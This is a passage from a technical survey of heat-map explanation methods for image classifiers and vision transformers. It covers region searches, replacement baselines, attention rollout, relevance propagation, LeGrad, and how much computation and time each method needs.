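RISE values differ between the two cases, but even an irrelevant patch would get 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The two RISE maps would look identical in software that scales each map from its minimum to its maximum. Only occlusion gives visibly different maps, and its map for the first case is blank.

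### Searching for a region

Other methods look for a region that is enough by itself to keep the prediction, or for one whose loss destroys it. Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations (2017) look for a small region to hide:

$$\min_{S}\; u(D \setminus S) + \lambda |S|.$$

Here $S$ is the hidden region. The result is the region whose loss lowers the score most, with a cost of $\lambda$ for every part it hides. Extremal perturbations, which Fong and colleagues introduced in 2019, look for the best region to keep:

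$$\max_{S}\; u(S) \quad \text{subject to } |S| = k.$$

The result is the region of size $k$ that gives the highest score by itself.

Neither method can try every region, so both use masks with values between 0 and 1 and improve them step by step with gradients. Unlike occlusion, this requires access to the model's internals. Sakowicz notes that such a search resembles an adversarial attack, in which tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels fool a classifier. The method adds a regularisation term to rule out such changes.

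The two kinds of search can highlight different regions of the same photograph. Suppose the model predicts "boxer" whenever the muzzle is visible, or the ears and collar are both visible. The muzzle is the smallest region that keeps the prediction, but hiding it doesn't destroy the prediction because the ears and collar remain. Destroying the prediction requires hiding the muzzle and either the ears or the collar. In the photograph of the two boxers, either dog is enough to keep the prediction, so destroying it requires hiding both. A map that marks only the left dog may correctly show a region that is enough for the prediction, but a user could wrongly conclude from it that the right dog didn't matter.

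Sufficient input subsets, a method by Carter and colleagues, removes pixels or other inputs one at a time until the model's confidence drops. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches more systematically with delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. In that paper, a set is sufficient if the most probable class stays the same when only that set is active, and a sufficient set is 1-minimal if removing any single member changes the class.

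The algorithm splits the set in two and tests removing each half. If the prediction doesn't change, it discards that half and repeats the process with the rest. Otherwise it tests removing smaller pieces. In an example by Khadka and colleagues, only units 2 and 4 out of eight are necessary. The algorithm discards units 5 to 8 in one step, then unit 1, then unit 3.

A 1-minimal set may not be the smallest. In the muzzle example, both {muzzle} and {ears, collar} are 1-minimal, and a search that discards the muzzle first will end with the ears and the collar. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds one of possibly many such sets, because finding the smallest is intractable (NP-hard).

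For networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, DD-CAM uses a shortcut that tests each unit only once. Khadka and colleagues state that the result is still 1-minimal, but this isn't guaranteed when some units count against the class. Suppose three units add 2, 2 and −3 to the boxer logit's lead over the next class, for a total lead of 1. Removing either of the first two would reverse the lead, so the shortcut keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 4. Removing either of the remaining two would no longer change the prediction.

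In a convolutional network, DD-CAM's units are feature maps from the last layer instead of areas of the photograph. Its heat map is a weighted sum of the feature maps it keeps. The guarantee applies to those feature maps, so a photograph reduced to the areas that are bright in the heat map may get a different label.

### What replaces a hidden part?

The baseline that replaces a hidden part affects which parts look important:

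| Replacement | Used by | What the change in score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or another fixed colour | Occlusion, RISE, LIME | The effect of painting the part that colour | A part that already has this colour looks unimportant |
| Blur | Meaningful and extremal perturbations | The effect of losing fine detail | Large, smooth shapes remain visible |
| Content from other images | KernelSHAP | The average effect of swapping in unrelated content | The result looks like a collage |
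| Content generated to fit the surroundings | FIDO-CA | The effect of losing what the surroundings don't reveal | The generator may put the evidence back |

Blurring a mountain removes the texture of the rock but leaves the outline against the sky, so the model's score for "mountain" might hardly fall. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring doesn't fully remove part of an image, because the blurred pixels still depend on the originals.

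Sarpong and Commey distinguish three meanings of an absent feature: a fixed reference value, a value drawn from other inputs regardless of what is visible, and a value that fits the visible features. Averaging over the second kind of value gives the same scores as averaging over the third only when the features are independent of each other. Parts of a photograph aren't independent, since a dog's face usually comes with a dog's body.

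### Are masked photographs too unfamiliar?

A photograph with a grey square over the dog's face looks unlike the images the classifier was trained on. If the score falls, the cause may be the hidden face, the square's sharp edges, or the strangeness of the whole picture. The scattered holes in RISE and LIME masks create the same ambiguity.

Covert and colleagues state the problem in terms of probability. If the model's output is an estimate of how likely each class is, then its output for a partly visible photograph should be

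$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

the average output over all the photographs that share the visible part. They prove that no other way of removing parts obeys the laws of probability for the real distribution of photographs. A fixed grey fill would obey them only in a world where the hidden pixels were always grey.

One reply to the objection is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, as FIDO-CA does in its search for a sufficient region. Covert and colleagues report that occlusion, LIME and meaningful perturbations did better on many metrics when Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used generated fills with them.

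Realistic fills also have a drawback, because they can restore the feature that was hidden. Suppose a model gives "boxer" a score of 1 if the image contains a red collar and 0 otherwise. In the training photographs, every boxer wears such a collar and no other animal does, and one photograph in ten shows a boxer. If a user hides the collar in a photograph of a boxer, a perfect generator paints it back because the boxer's face is still visible. The score stays at 1, so occlusion gives the collar a value of 0, although the collar is the only thing the model uses. With the same fill, the collar and the face each get a Shapley value of 0.45. If the hidden parts are filled with content from random photographs instead, both methods give the collar 0.9 and the face 0.

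Covert and colleagues accept this limitation. They recommend realistic fills for finding out which parts carry information about the class, and suggest that other fills may be better for finding out how the model computes its output. A classifier returns a score for any image, so its response to a photograph masked with grey squares is a real fact about the model, but it doesn't show that the model handles ordinary photographs in the same way.

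Another response is to train a model to handle hidden regions. Developers can hide random parts of the photographs during training, so that the model learns to treat the fill as missing information. They can also leave the original model unchanged and train a second one to match its outputs on masked photographs. Covert and colleagues prove that, with ideal training and masks chosen independently of the photographs, both approaches give the same average as a perfect generator, so both would also give the face credit for the collar. The map also describes the newly trained model, which may differ from the one the user wanted to explain.

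DD-CAM avoids choosing a fill colour by setting units in a deep layer to zero, which Khadka and colleagues consider a natural way to represent absence. This is convincing for a feature map after a ReLU, where zero already means that the feature wasn't found. It is less clear for a transformer's tokens, whose values can be positive or negative. In both cases, zeroing many units at once may still create a combination that the later layers never received in training.

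None of these replies shows which fill is right for a given photograph, but comparing several fills can expose some errors. If a region looks important when it is filled with grey but not with blur or unrelated content, the grey square itself may have caused the drop in score.

### Differences between runs

Most methods that use random masks give a slightly different map each time. Suppose RISE uses 4,000 hard-edged masks with $p = 0.5$, and the scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An irrelevant patch should get a value of 0.5. But RISE divides by the expected number of masks in which the patch is visible, which is 2,000, and the actual number typically differs from this by about 32, which shifts the value by about 0.008. The variation in the scores adds an error of about 0.0045, for a combined standard error of about 0.009. The ranking of two patches whose true values differ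 by 0.005 can therefore easily reverse from one run to the next.

Dividing by the actual number of masks would remove the larger source of error. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it requires four times as many masks.

Finer grids need more masks. Sakowicz observed that RISE maps settled quickly on grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side, but were coarse. Above 12 cells per side, the maps were noisy unless he used more than 10,000 masks. One reason is that a mask with small cells rarely shows a whole feature. If the muzzle covers 4 cells and $p = 0.5$, one mask in 16 shows all of it. On a grid twice as fine, the muzzle covers 16 cells, and only one mask in 65,536 shows all of it.

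Some masks hide the whole image, so they give no information about where the evidence is. On a 4 by 4 grid with $p = 0.1$, nearly a fifth of the masks do this. Sakowicz modified RISE to avoid such masks and replaced the square cells with irregular polygons. Together, the two changes modestly improved deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet photographs.

LIME's map also depends on how the software draws the superpixels. If one superpixel covers both the dog's ear and part of the sofa, LIME gives both the same value. Occlusion with a fixed colour gives the same map every time because it has no random step, but with generated fills the map also varies between runs. Fixing the random seed makes any of these maps repeatable but no more accurate. Running the method with several seeds shows which bright areas persist.

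## How are heat maps made for vision transformers?

Methods that hide parts of an image work on vision transformers unchanged, because they need only the model's outputs. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are harder to transfer because they were designed for convolutional networks.

### From feature maps to tokens

In a convolutional network, each cell of a late feature map describes the area around its own position in the photograph. In a transformer, an attention step can carry information from any patch to any token, so by the last layers the token for a patch of sofa may mostly describe a dog elsewhere in the photograph. Residual connections reduce this mixing by adding each token's old value to its update, which keeps some of the original content.

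Grad-CAM does not work at the last layer of a standard vision transformer. The model computes its class scores from the final classification token alone, so the gradient for every final patch token is zero (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*). Users therefore have to pick an earlier layer. Chefer and colleagues chose the last attention layer, while Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024, *LeGrad*) tried several and chose layer 8 of 12.

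Most transformer methods produce one value per patch. For ViT-B/16, a widely used model with patches 16 pixels wide, the map has 14 by 14 values, four times as many as a Grad-CAM map from the last layer of ResNet-50. But a patch that contains both the edge of the dog's ear and a piece of sofa gets a single value, and enlarging the map can't separate them. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) considers such maps too coarse and introduces AHA, an explainer trained to output a value for every pixel.

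### Raw attention and attention rollout

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from each token, including itself. The simplest heat map, raw attention, shows the classification token's last-layer weights for the patches, averaged over the heads.

These weights refer to the tokens that enter the last layer, which already contain information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the input. If $W_l$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $l$, rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection and multiplies the layers together:

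$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1.$$

The heat map is the classification token's row of the result.

Take a transformer with two layers and three tokens: the classification token, a dog patch and a sofa patch, in that order. Each row below gives the weights with which one token takes in information from all three:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

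In the second layer, the classification token's weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so raw attention makes the sofa three times as important as the dog. Adding the identity changes this row to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and multiplying it by $A_1$ gives (0.48, 0.31, 0.21). The dog now ranks above the sofa. The sofa token, which had received information from the dog patch in the first layer, contributed 0.15 of the dog's 0.31.

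A rollout value is the share of the final classification token that would come from a patch if the layers only averaged tokens in these proportions. Real layers also transform the tokens, and the residual connection and the attention step may not contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing propagation through attention, not how the tokens change.

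Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time in 2,000 sentences. In the last layer, the rank correlation between the attention scores and the effect of blanking was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.70 for attention flow, their alternative to rollout, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. Rollout's advantage over raw attention was much smaller for DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, where the correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

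### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight determines how much of a patch's information the classification token receives, but the effect on the class score also depends on what that information is. Suppose a transformer has a single attention step and its logits are linear in the result. The classification token gives 0.15 of its attention to itself, which adds nothing to either logit, and the rest to three patches:

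| Patch | Attention weight | Boxer logit per unit of attention | Contribution to boxer logit | Contribution to tiger-cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Cat | 0.50 | −4 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog's collar | 0.05 | 16 | 0.8 | 0 |

The raw attention map is brightest on the cat, although the cat lowers the boxer logit. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't indicate evidence against a class.

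The attention weights are also the same whether the user wants to explain "boxer" or "tiger cat", because the two classes differ only in the classifier applied to the final token. Rollout uses only these weights, so it gives the same map for every class and doesn't explain a class score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as a close readout of how the transformer routes information, which is a reasonable use for it.

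### Relevance combined with gradients

Chefer and colleagues keep the matrix product of rollout but replace the attention weights with a quantity that depends on the class:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot R_l)^+\big].$$

The computation has four steps:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and propagate it back through the network with rules based on LRP, recording the relevance $R_l$ of every attention weight.
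2. Compute the gradient $\nabla A_l$ of the class score with respect to the same weights.
3. Multiply the two, set negative products to zero and average over the heads, which the formula writes as $\mathbb{E}_h$.
4. Add the identity and multiply the layers together, as in rollout.

The residual connections needed a special rule because LRP produces very large shares when two contributions nearly cancel. If a connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, LRP gives them shares of +100 and −99, which Chefer and colleagues rescale to about 0.503 and 0.497. This keeps the shares small but turns the negative one positive.

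The result shows which patches have attention links to the classification token that are both relevant to the class and able to raise its score. Multiplying by the gradient and clipping destroy completeness, so the values aren't shares of the logit. Clipping can also fail to remove evidence against the class. In the table, the cat's link could have a negative relevance and a negative gradient for "boxer", and clipping would keep their positive product. A simpler method from the same group, which Bousselham and colleagues call CheferCAM, multiplies the gradient by the attention weight instead of the relevance. The weight is never negative, so a link with a negative gradient always gets zero.

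### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, returns to the original aim of LRP and tries to divide the logit itself. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, summarise its rules for the three operations that ordinary LRP can't handle:

- **Products of attention weights and token values.** The rule divides the relevance equally between the two factors. The dog's face contributes 3 to the boxer logit, so 1.5 goes to the information in the patch and 1.5 to the attention weight.
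- **The softmax that produces the attention weights.** A first-order approximation sends the weight's share back to the tokens that determined it. A patch can therefore get credit for directing attention to the dog's face, even if it contributes nothing else.
- **Layer normalisation.** The relevance passes through unchanged. Gradient times input would lose it here, because doubling all the inputs to a normalisation step leaves its output the same, and the products of gradient and input then add up to zero.

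Software can do all of this in one backward pass with altered rules and then multiply the result by the input, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes for a forecasting model. An AttnLRP value is a patch's approximate share of the logit, including the part that comes from its effect on the attention weights. A related rule, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so it would assign the full 3 to the information in the patch.

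AttnLRP's softmax rule can lose some of the relevance passing through a transformer block, although Nishankar and colleagues credit the method with preserving the total. The rule multiplies each raw attention score by a slope, so if all the raw scores are zero, it passes back no relevance even though every token receives equal attention.

Losses are larger in newer designs. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. Rollout is undefined for such a model, and AttnLRP has no published rules for the merging steps. When Nishankar and colleagues filled the gaps with ordinary gradients in five models of this kind, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The maps still located objects well, so looking at them would not have revealed the fault.

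Nishankar and colleagues' own method, HiLRP, divides the operations in these models into four types, each with a rule that preserves the total. On EfficientViT, the brightest point of the HiLRP map fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. This is weak evidence, because they also found that a fixed blob in the middle of the image did extremely well on the same test.

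### LeGrad

LeGrad drops both the attention weights and the relevance and uses only the gradient. For each layer, it computes a class score $s^l$ directly from that layer's tokens, as if the network ended there, and takes its gradient with respect to the layer's attention weights:

$$E^l_j = \frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{ij}}\right)^+.$$

Here $h$ is the number of heads, $n$ the number of patches, and $A^l_{ij}$ the attention from token $i$ to patch $j$. LeGrad then averages the maps from all layers. A high value means that the class score would rise if the tokens' attention to this patch increased slightly.

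In the table above, this would give 10 to the dog's face, 0 to the cat and 16 to the collar. The collar would be the brightest patch, although the model barely used it. Multiplying gradients by attention weights, as CheferCAM does, would rank the face first, with a score of 3 against the collar's 0.8. The two maps differ in the same way that a plain gradient map differs from a gradient-times-input map.

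LeGrad avoids a common artefact of raw attention maps, which often have a few very bright spots in the background where tokens attract attention regardless of what the image shows. Bousselham and colleagues observed the same spots in CheferCAM maps. Attention to these tokens barely affects the class score, so the gradients there are small and LeGrad leaves the spots dark.

### How the methods compared

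Both papers tested their methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They removed up to 90% of the pixels in the order given by each map and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area is better when the most important pixels are removed first, because a good map should make accuracy fall quickly, and a larger area is better when the least important are removed first. All the maps in the table explain the predicted class.

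| Method | Most important first, Chefer and colleagues | Least important first, Chefer and colleagues | Most important first, Bousselham and colleagues | Least important first, Bousselham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 24.01 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 20.06 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 26.89 | 43.17 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 17.01 | 54.19 |
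| CheferCAM | – | – | 17.30 | 54.68 |
| LeGrad | – | – | 15.20 | 54.72 |

The papers' results for raw attention and rollout are almost identical, but their Grad-CAM results differ by 7 points in the first test, probably because of the choice of layer. A poor Grad-CAM result on a transformer may therefore reflect how the method was adapted rather than Grad-CAM in general.

Rollout does well for a method that ignores the class. When the least important pixels are removed first, it beats Grad-CAM by 10 to 12 points and trails the other class-specific methods in the table by about 1 to 1.6 points. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map of everything the transformer attended to will often cover the right area. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved LeGrad to 14.13 and 56.43 and Chefer and colleagues' method to 16.04 and 55.04 in their own test. Rollout's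 scores stayed the same because its map doesn't depend on the class.

Chefer and colleagues also ran their method on the last layer alone, without the matrix product, and got 18.01 and 52.43, so most of its advantage over raw attention comes from the relevance and the gradients. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) found that TransLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, did better on chest X-rays than the other methods it tested.

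### Removing tokens and searching over patches

A transformer accepts a sequence of any length, so a user can hide a patch by deleting its token, without having to choose a fill colour. Schinagl and colleagues describe three methods that work with patches in this spirit:

- **ViT-CX** (Xie and colleagues, 2023) scores patch tokens by their causal effect on the model's output. A patch is important if the output depends on what its token contains, however much attention it received.
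- **TIS** runs the model on subsets of the tokens. A patch is important if the score suffers when the tokens left out include it.
- **MDA** (Metric-Driven Attributions) searches, separately for each image, for the order and size of patch changes that give the best deletion and insertion scores. "Important" means whatever ranking does best on those tests, so a good result on them is no independent evidence for the map.

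When a token is deleted, the softmax redistributes its attention among the tokens that remain. In the example with the face, the cat and the collar, the boxer logit is $3 - 2 + 0.8 = 1.8$. Deleting the cat removes a contribution of −2, which alone would raise the logit to 3.8. But the cat held half of the attention, so the remaining weights double and the logit rises to 7.6. A map based on deletion gives the cat −5.8, while its contribution in the intact model was −2. Both numbers are correct, but −5.8 also includes the effect of redistributing the cat's attention. A model trained only on full grids of patches may also respond strangely to a photograph with many tokens missing.

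### Attention and Shapley values

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tried to get Shapley values without running the model on many masked inputs. They multiplied each attention weight by its positive gradient, averaged over all heads and layers, and used the resulting table in place of the model. Computing the table takes one forward and one backward pass, and the score of any set of tokens is a sum of its entries.

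In their simplest version, the score of a set is the sum of its tokens' entries in the classification token's row. Each token adds the same amount to every set, so its Shapley value equals its entry. The face, the cat and the collar would get 3, 0 and 0.8, the same values as the attention-times-gradient product. Two other versions use the entries between pairs of tokens, so the values can reflect some interactions. In all three versions, the Shapley properties hold for the table but not for the model's own score.

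On text classifiers, the simplest version matched SHAP within the margin of error, and versions that used attention weights without gradients did much worse. Eggen and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, but only for its sensitivity to concepts, so their results don't show how good the patch maps would be for images.

### Models that join images and text

CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors and measures how similar they are. It has no fixed list of classes, so a heat map can explain the image's similarity to any phrase, such as "a photo of a cat". Gradient and relevance methods can be used with CLIP by starting from this similarity instead of a logit. Bousselham and colleagues do this with LeGrad, and Nishankar and colleagues with HiLRP. Raw attention and rollout give an image the same map whatever the phrase.

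Part of LeGrad's large lead on OpenImagesV7, whose validation set has 5,827 classes, probably comes from the scoring method. With an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 model, LeGrad's overlap with the labelled points was 48.38%, against 9.44% for TextSpan, the next best method, and 0.94% for raw attention. The scoring scales each map from 0 to 1 and counts only values above 0.5, so a map with one extreme spot has almost nothing left above the threshold. On a segmentation test with ImageNet photographs, LeGrad beat TextSpan by 18 points on overlap (58.66% against 40.26%) but by only 1 point on average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold.

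On SigLIP, a similar model, every method highlighted certain background regions regardless of the text. Bousselham and colleagues therefore computed a second map for the empty phrase "a photo of" and blanked out every location that scored above 0.8 in it. This removes background highlights from the map, but it would also remove the highlight from a real object in one of those regions.

Rollout has a further problem with models that generate text about an image, because each token can take in information only from earlier ones. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model, large artefacts appeared on the last two image patches. Rollout's mean average precision on OpenImages was 43.6, against 65.5 for AtMan's own method, which manipulates the attention weights and measures how the output changes.

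In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) make CLIP-based classifiers produce their own patch maps. They trained one classifier on ImageNet with example heat maps and another without, then added the difference in parameters to classifiers for ten other datasets. This improved the explanations and largely preserved accuracy. The meaning of the numbers in these maps depends on the example maps used in training, which can come from SHAP, Grad-CAM or human annotators.

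## How much computation does each method need?

Raw attention maps need almost no computation beyond the forward pass that classifies the photograph, while exact Shapley values for a 7 by 7 grid of patches would take more than 500 trillion runs of the model. For many of the methods in between, the amount of computation depends on how many steps, noisy copies or masks the user chooses.

### Passes per image

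The table gives the number of passes for one photograph and one class. Here $d$ is the number of parts a method can hide, and $K$ is the number of feature maps in the chosen layer. Unless the table gives another setting, the examples use a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, and the methods that hide parts use 49 patches. A partial run repeats only the layers above the chosen one.

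| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Eigen-CAM, raw attention, attention rollout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, FORGrad, deconvnet, guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 1 of each |
| LRP, AttnLRP, HiLRP, CheferCAM, Chefer and colleagues' method | 1 | 1 | 1 of each |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM, LayerCAM | 1 | 1, down to the chosen layer | 1 of each |
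| LeGrad | 1 | 1 short pass per layer | 12 short passes in ViT-B/16 |
| Finer-CAM | 1 | 1 to 4 | Three comparison classes |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | Photograph and baseline |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | 1 per noisy copy | 1 per noisy copy | 50 of each |
| Integrated gradients, Guided IG, Blur IG, XRAI | 1 per step and baseline | 1 per step and baseline | 20 to 300 of each |
| Expected gradients | 1 per random draw | 1 per random draw | 200 of each |
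| ReciproCAM | 1, plus 1 partial run per cell | 0 | 49 partial runs |
| Ablation-CAM, DD-CAM with its shortcut | 1, plus 1 partial run per feature map | 0 | 2,048 partial runs |
| Score-CAM | $K + 2$ | 0 | 2,050 |
| Occlusion | 1 per position, plus 1 | 0 | 50, or 626 for a 32-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 per mask | 0 | 1,000 |
| Shapley values from random orders | About $d$ per order | 0 | 1,225 for 25 orders |
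| Exact Shapley values | $2^d$ | 0 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| RISE | 1 per mask | 0 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Sobol indices | $N(d+2)$ for $N$ base masks | 0 | 1,632 for $N = 32$ |
| HSIC | 1 per mask | 0 | 1,000 |
| Meaningful and extremal perturbations | 1 per search step | 1 per search step | Several hundred of each |
| ViT-CX, TIS | 1 per masked copy or subset of tokens | 0 | Varies |
| MDA | 1 per tested change | Varies | A new search for every image |
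| Trained explainer | 1, through the second network | 0 | 1, after training |

Most of these counts follow Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* and the complexity table in the survey by Sarpong and Commey, but both contain some entries that don't match the algorithms.

Captum's description of exact Shapley values counts $d \times d!$ runs for an image split into $d$ parts, because it goes through every order in which the parts could appear. Many of these orders include the same sets of visible parts, so software that stores and reuses scores needs only one run per set. Four parts then need 16 runs instead of 96, and ten parts need 1,024 instead of about 36 million.

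Captum also multiplies by the number of features when it estimates the computation needed for adding noise to an image. This is correct when the underlying method hides one feature at a time. But SmoothGrad gets the derivatives for all 150,528 pixel values from one backward pass, so 50 noisy copies need 50 forward and 50 backward passes, not 7.5 million of each.

For KernelSHAP, Sarpong and Commey multiply the number of masks by the number of parts, $d$, but each masked copy needs only one run. For example, 1,000 masks on 49 patches take 1,000 runs, not 49,000. A larger $d$ does increase the computation for the linear regression afterwards, and it may require more masks. The factor $d$ does belong in the calculation when Shapley values are estimated from random orders, because the software then reveals the parts one by one.

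Their entry for expected gradients multiplies the number of path steps by the number of samples, which gives the computation needed to run full integrated gradients for every baseline. The usual algorithm, which Captum calls GradientSHAP, draws one baseline and one random point on the path between it and the image, so 200 draws take 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

### Why a pass count is not a time

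A backward pass to the pixels takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The backward pass takes more in training because it also computes derivatives for the weights, which a heat map doesn't need. Each step of integrated gradients uses one forward and one backward pass, so 50 steps take about as much arithmetic as running the model on 100 masked copies in RISE.

A partial run can take far less computation than a full one. In a ResNet-50, only average pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. Removing one of that layer's feature maps therefore lowers the logit by exactly the map's average value times its weight in the classifier. Software could use this to calculate all 2,048 logit drops for Ablation-CAM without running the network again.

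A graphics processor (GPU) can process many images at once, so a single photograph leaves much of it idle. Methods whose runs don't depend on each other, such as RISE, SmoothGrad and ordinary integrated gradients, can use more of the GPU by processing images in large batches. A search for the best mask can't do this as easily, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. The same is true of Guided IG, because the gradient at each point determines where its path goes next.

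Memory limits the size of a batch. In a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's output once later layers have used it, but a backward pass needs many of these outputs again. The first convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 cells, which take 3.2 megabytes at four bytes per value. For a batch of 50 steps of integrated gradients, this one layer takes about 160 megabytes, and dozens of layers follow. The memory requirement that Captum lists for integrated gradients grows with the number of steps. Splitting the steps into smaller batches reduces the memory needed without changing the map, but the calculation may take longer.

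RISE uses memory for masks instead of stored layers. Storing 8,000 masks at full resolution takes 1.6 gigabytes, but the software can avoid this by storing only the coarse grids and their shifts.

The amount of computation also depends on how many classes need a map. Every forward pass returns scores for all the classes, so RISE, LIME and HSIC can reuse the scores of the masked copies they ran for "boxer" to make the map for "tiger cat" with almost no extra computation. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients need new backward passes for each class, and extremal perturbations need a new search.

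### Measured times

Schinagl and colleagues timed eight methods on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer GPU. They used two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 (196 patches) and ViT-B/32 (49 patches). AHA is their own trained explainer, which can also refine a map with a few extra steps on the photograph. The last column is the ViT-B/16 time multiplied by 50,000, the number of images in ImageNet's validation set.

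| Method | ViT-B/16, seconds per image | ViT-B/32, seconds per image | 50,000 images, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.006 | 0.005 | 5 minutes |
| Grad-CAM | 0.014 | 0.010 | 12 minutes |
| AHA | 0.016 | 0.016 | 13 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.157 | 3.5 hours |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.547 | 0.212 | 7.6 hours |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 0.763 | 11.9 hours |
| TIS | 1.167 | 0.416 | 16.2 hours |
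| MDA | 13.645 | 1.803 | 7.9 days |

All of these times, except perhaps MDA's, are too short to matter to someone explaining a single prediction, but they matter to someone checking a whole dataset for shortcuts. The fast methods could finish sooner than the times in the last column, because software can process many photographs together.

MDA is nearly eight times faster on ViT-B/32. It searches over patches, and ViT-B/32 has a quarter as many, so MDA has fewer changes to test and each test takes less computation. Without refinement, AHA takes the same time on both models because it never runs the classifier.

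Users can learn little from small differences in running time between fast methods. Schinagl and colleagues also compared methods on ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network. Grad-CAM took 0.004 seconds and HiResCAM took 0.019, although both need one forward and one backward pass. AHA took 0.005 seconds, a third of its time in the transformer tests. Such gaps probably come from the software or the way the timer ran.

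In the same comparison, Score-CAM took 0.821 seconds, about 200 times as long as Grad-CAM. ConvNeXt Small ends in 768 feature maps, so Score-CAM needed about 770 forward passes. With batching, each pass took roughly a millisecond. Ablation-CAM took nearly as long as Score-CAM, at 0.742 seconds, so the software probably reran most of the network for every feature map, not just the last layers.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, include RISE and extremal perturbations in an older comparison on a Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU. They explained 210 images from VOC-2007, a dataset with 20 classes, and 1,000 from COCO-2014, whose photographs usually show more kinds of object. For each image, they merged the maps of all the classes it contained. Dividing their totals for ResNet-50 by the number of images gives these times:

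| Method | VOC-2007, seconds per image | COCO-2014, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Their trained explainer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| iGOS++ | 33.1 | 69.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 81.7 | 96.0 |

iGOS++ is another method that searches for a mask step by step. It took twice as long on COCO, and Grad-CAM's time nearly doubled, while RISE took almost the same time on both datasets. This fits the number of classes per photograph, since RISE gets every class from the same masked copies.

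RISE usually needs thousands of runs of the model, but on VOC it took only about 280 times as long as Grad-CAM. Extremal perturbations took six times as long as RISE, even though a search typically has only hundreds of steps. Each step includes a backward pass and can't start until the previous one finishes.

The two comparisons used different GPUs, classifiers and software, so their results can't be merged into one ranking. Fel and colleagues report another figure, 20 seconds per image, for methods that optimise a mask.

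### How error falls with the number of masks

For the irrelevant patch in the earlier example, the standard error of the RISE value is about $0.57/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ masks. It is about $0.28/\sqrt{N}$ if the software divides by the actual number of masks that show the patch instead of the expected number.

| Masks | Error, expected number | Error, actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
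| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 8,000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 32,000 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Changing the divisor reduces the error about as much as running four times as many masks, and it requires no extra computation. The gain depends on the scores. If they averaged 0.05 instead of 0.5, with the same standard deviation, most of the error would come from the variation in the scores, and changing the divisor would hardly help.

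### Learning more from each run

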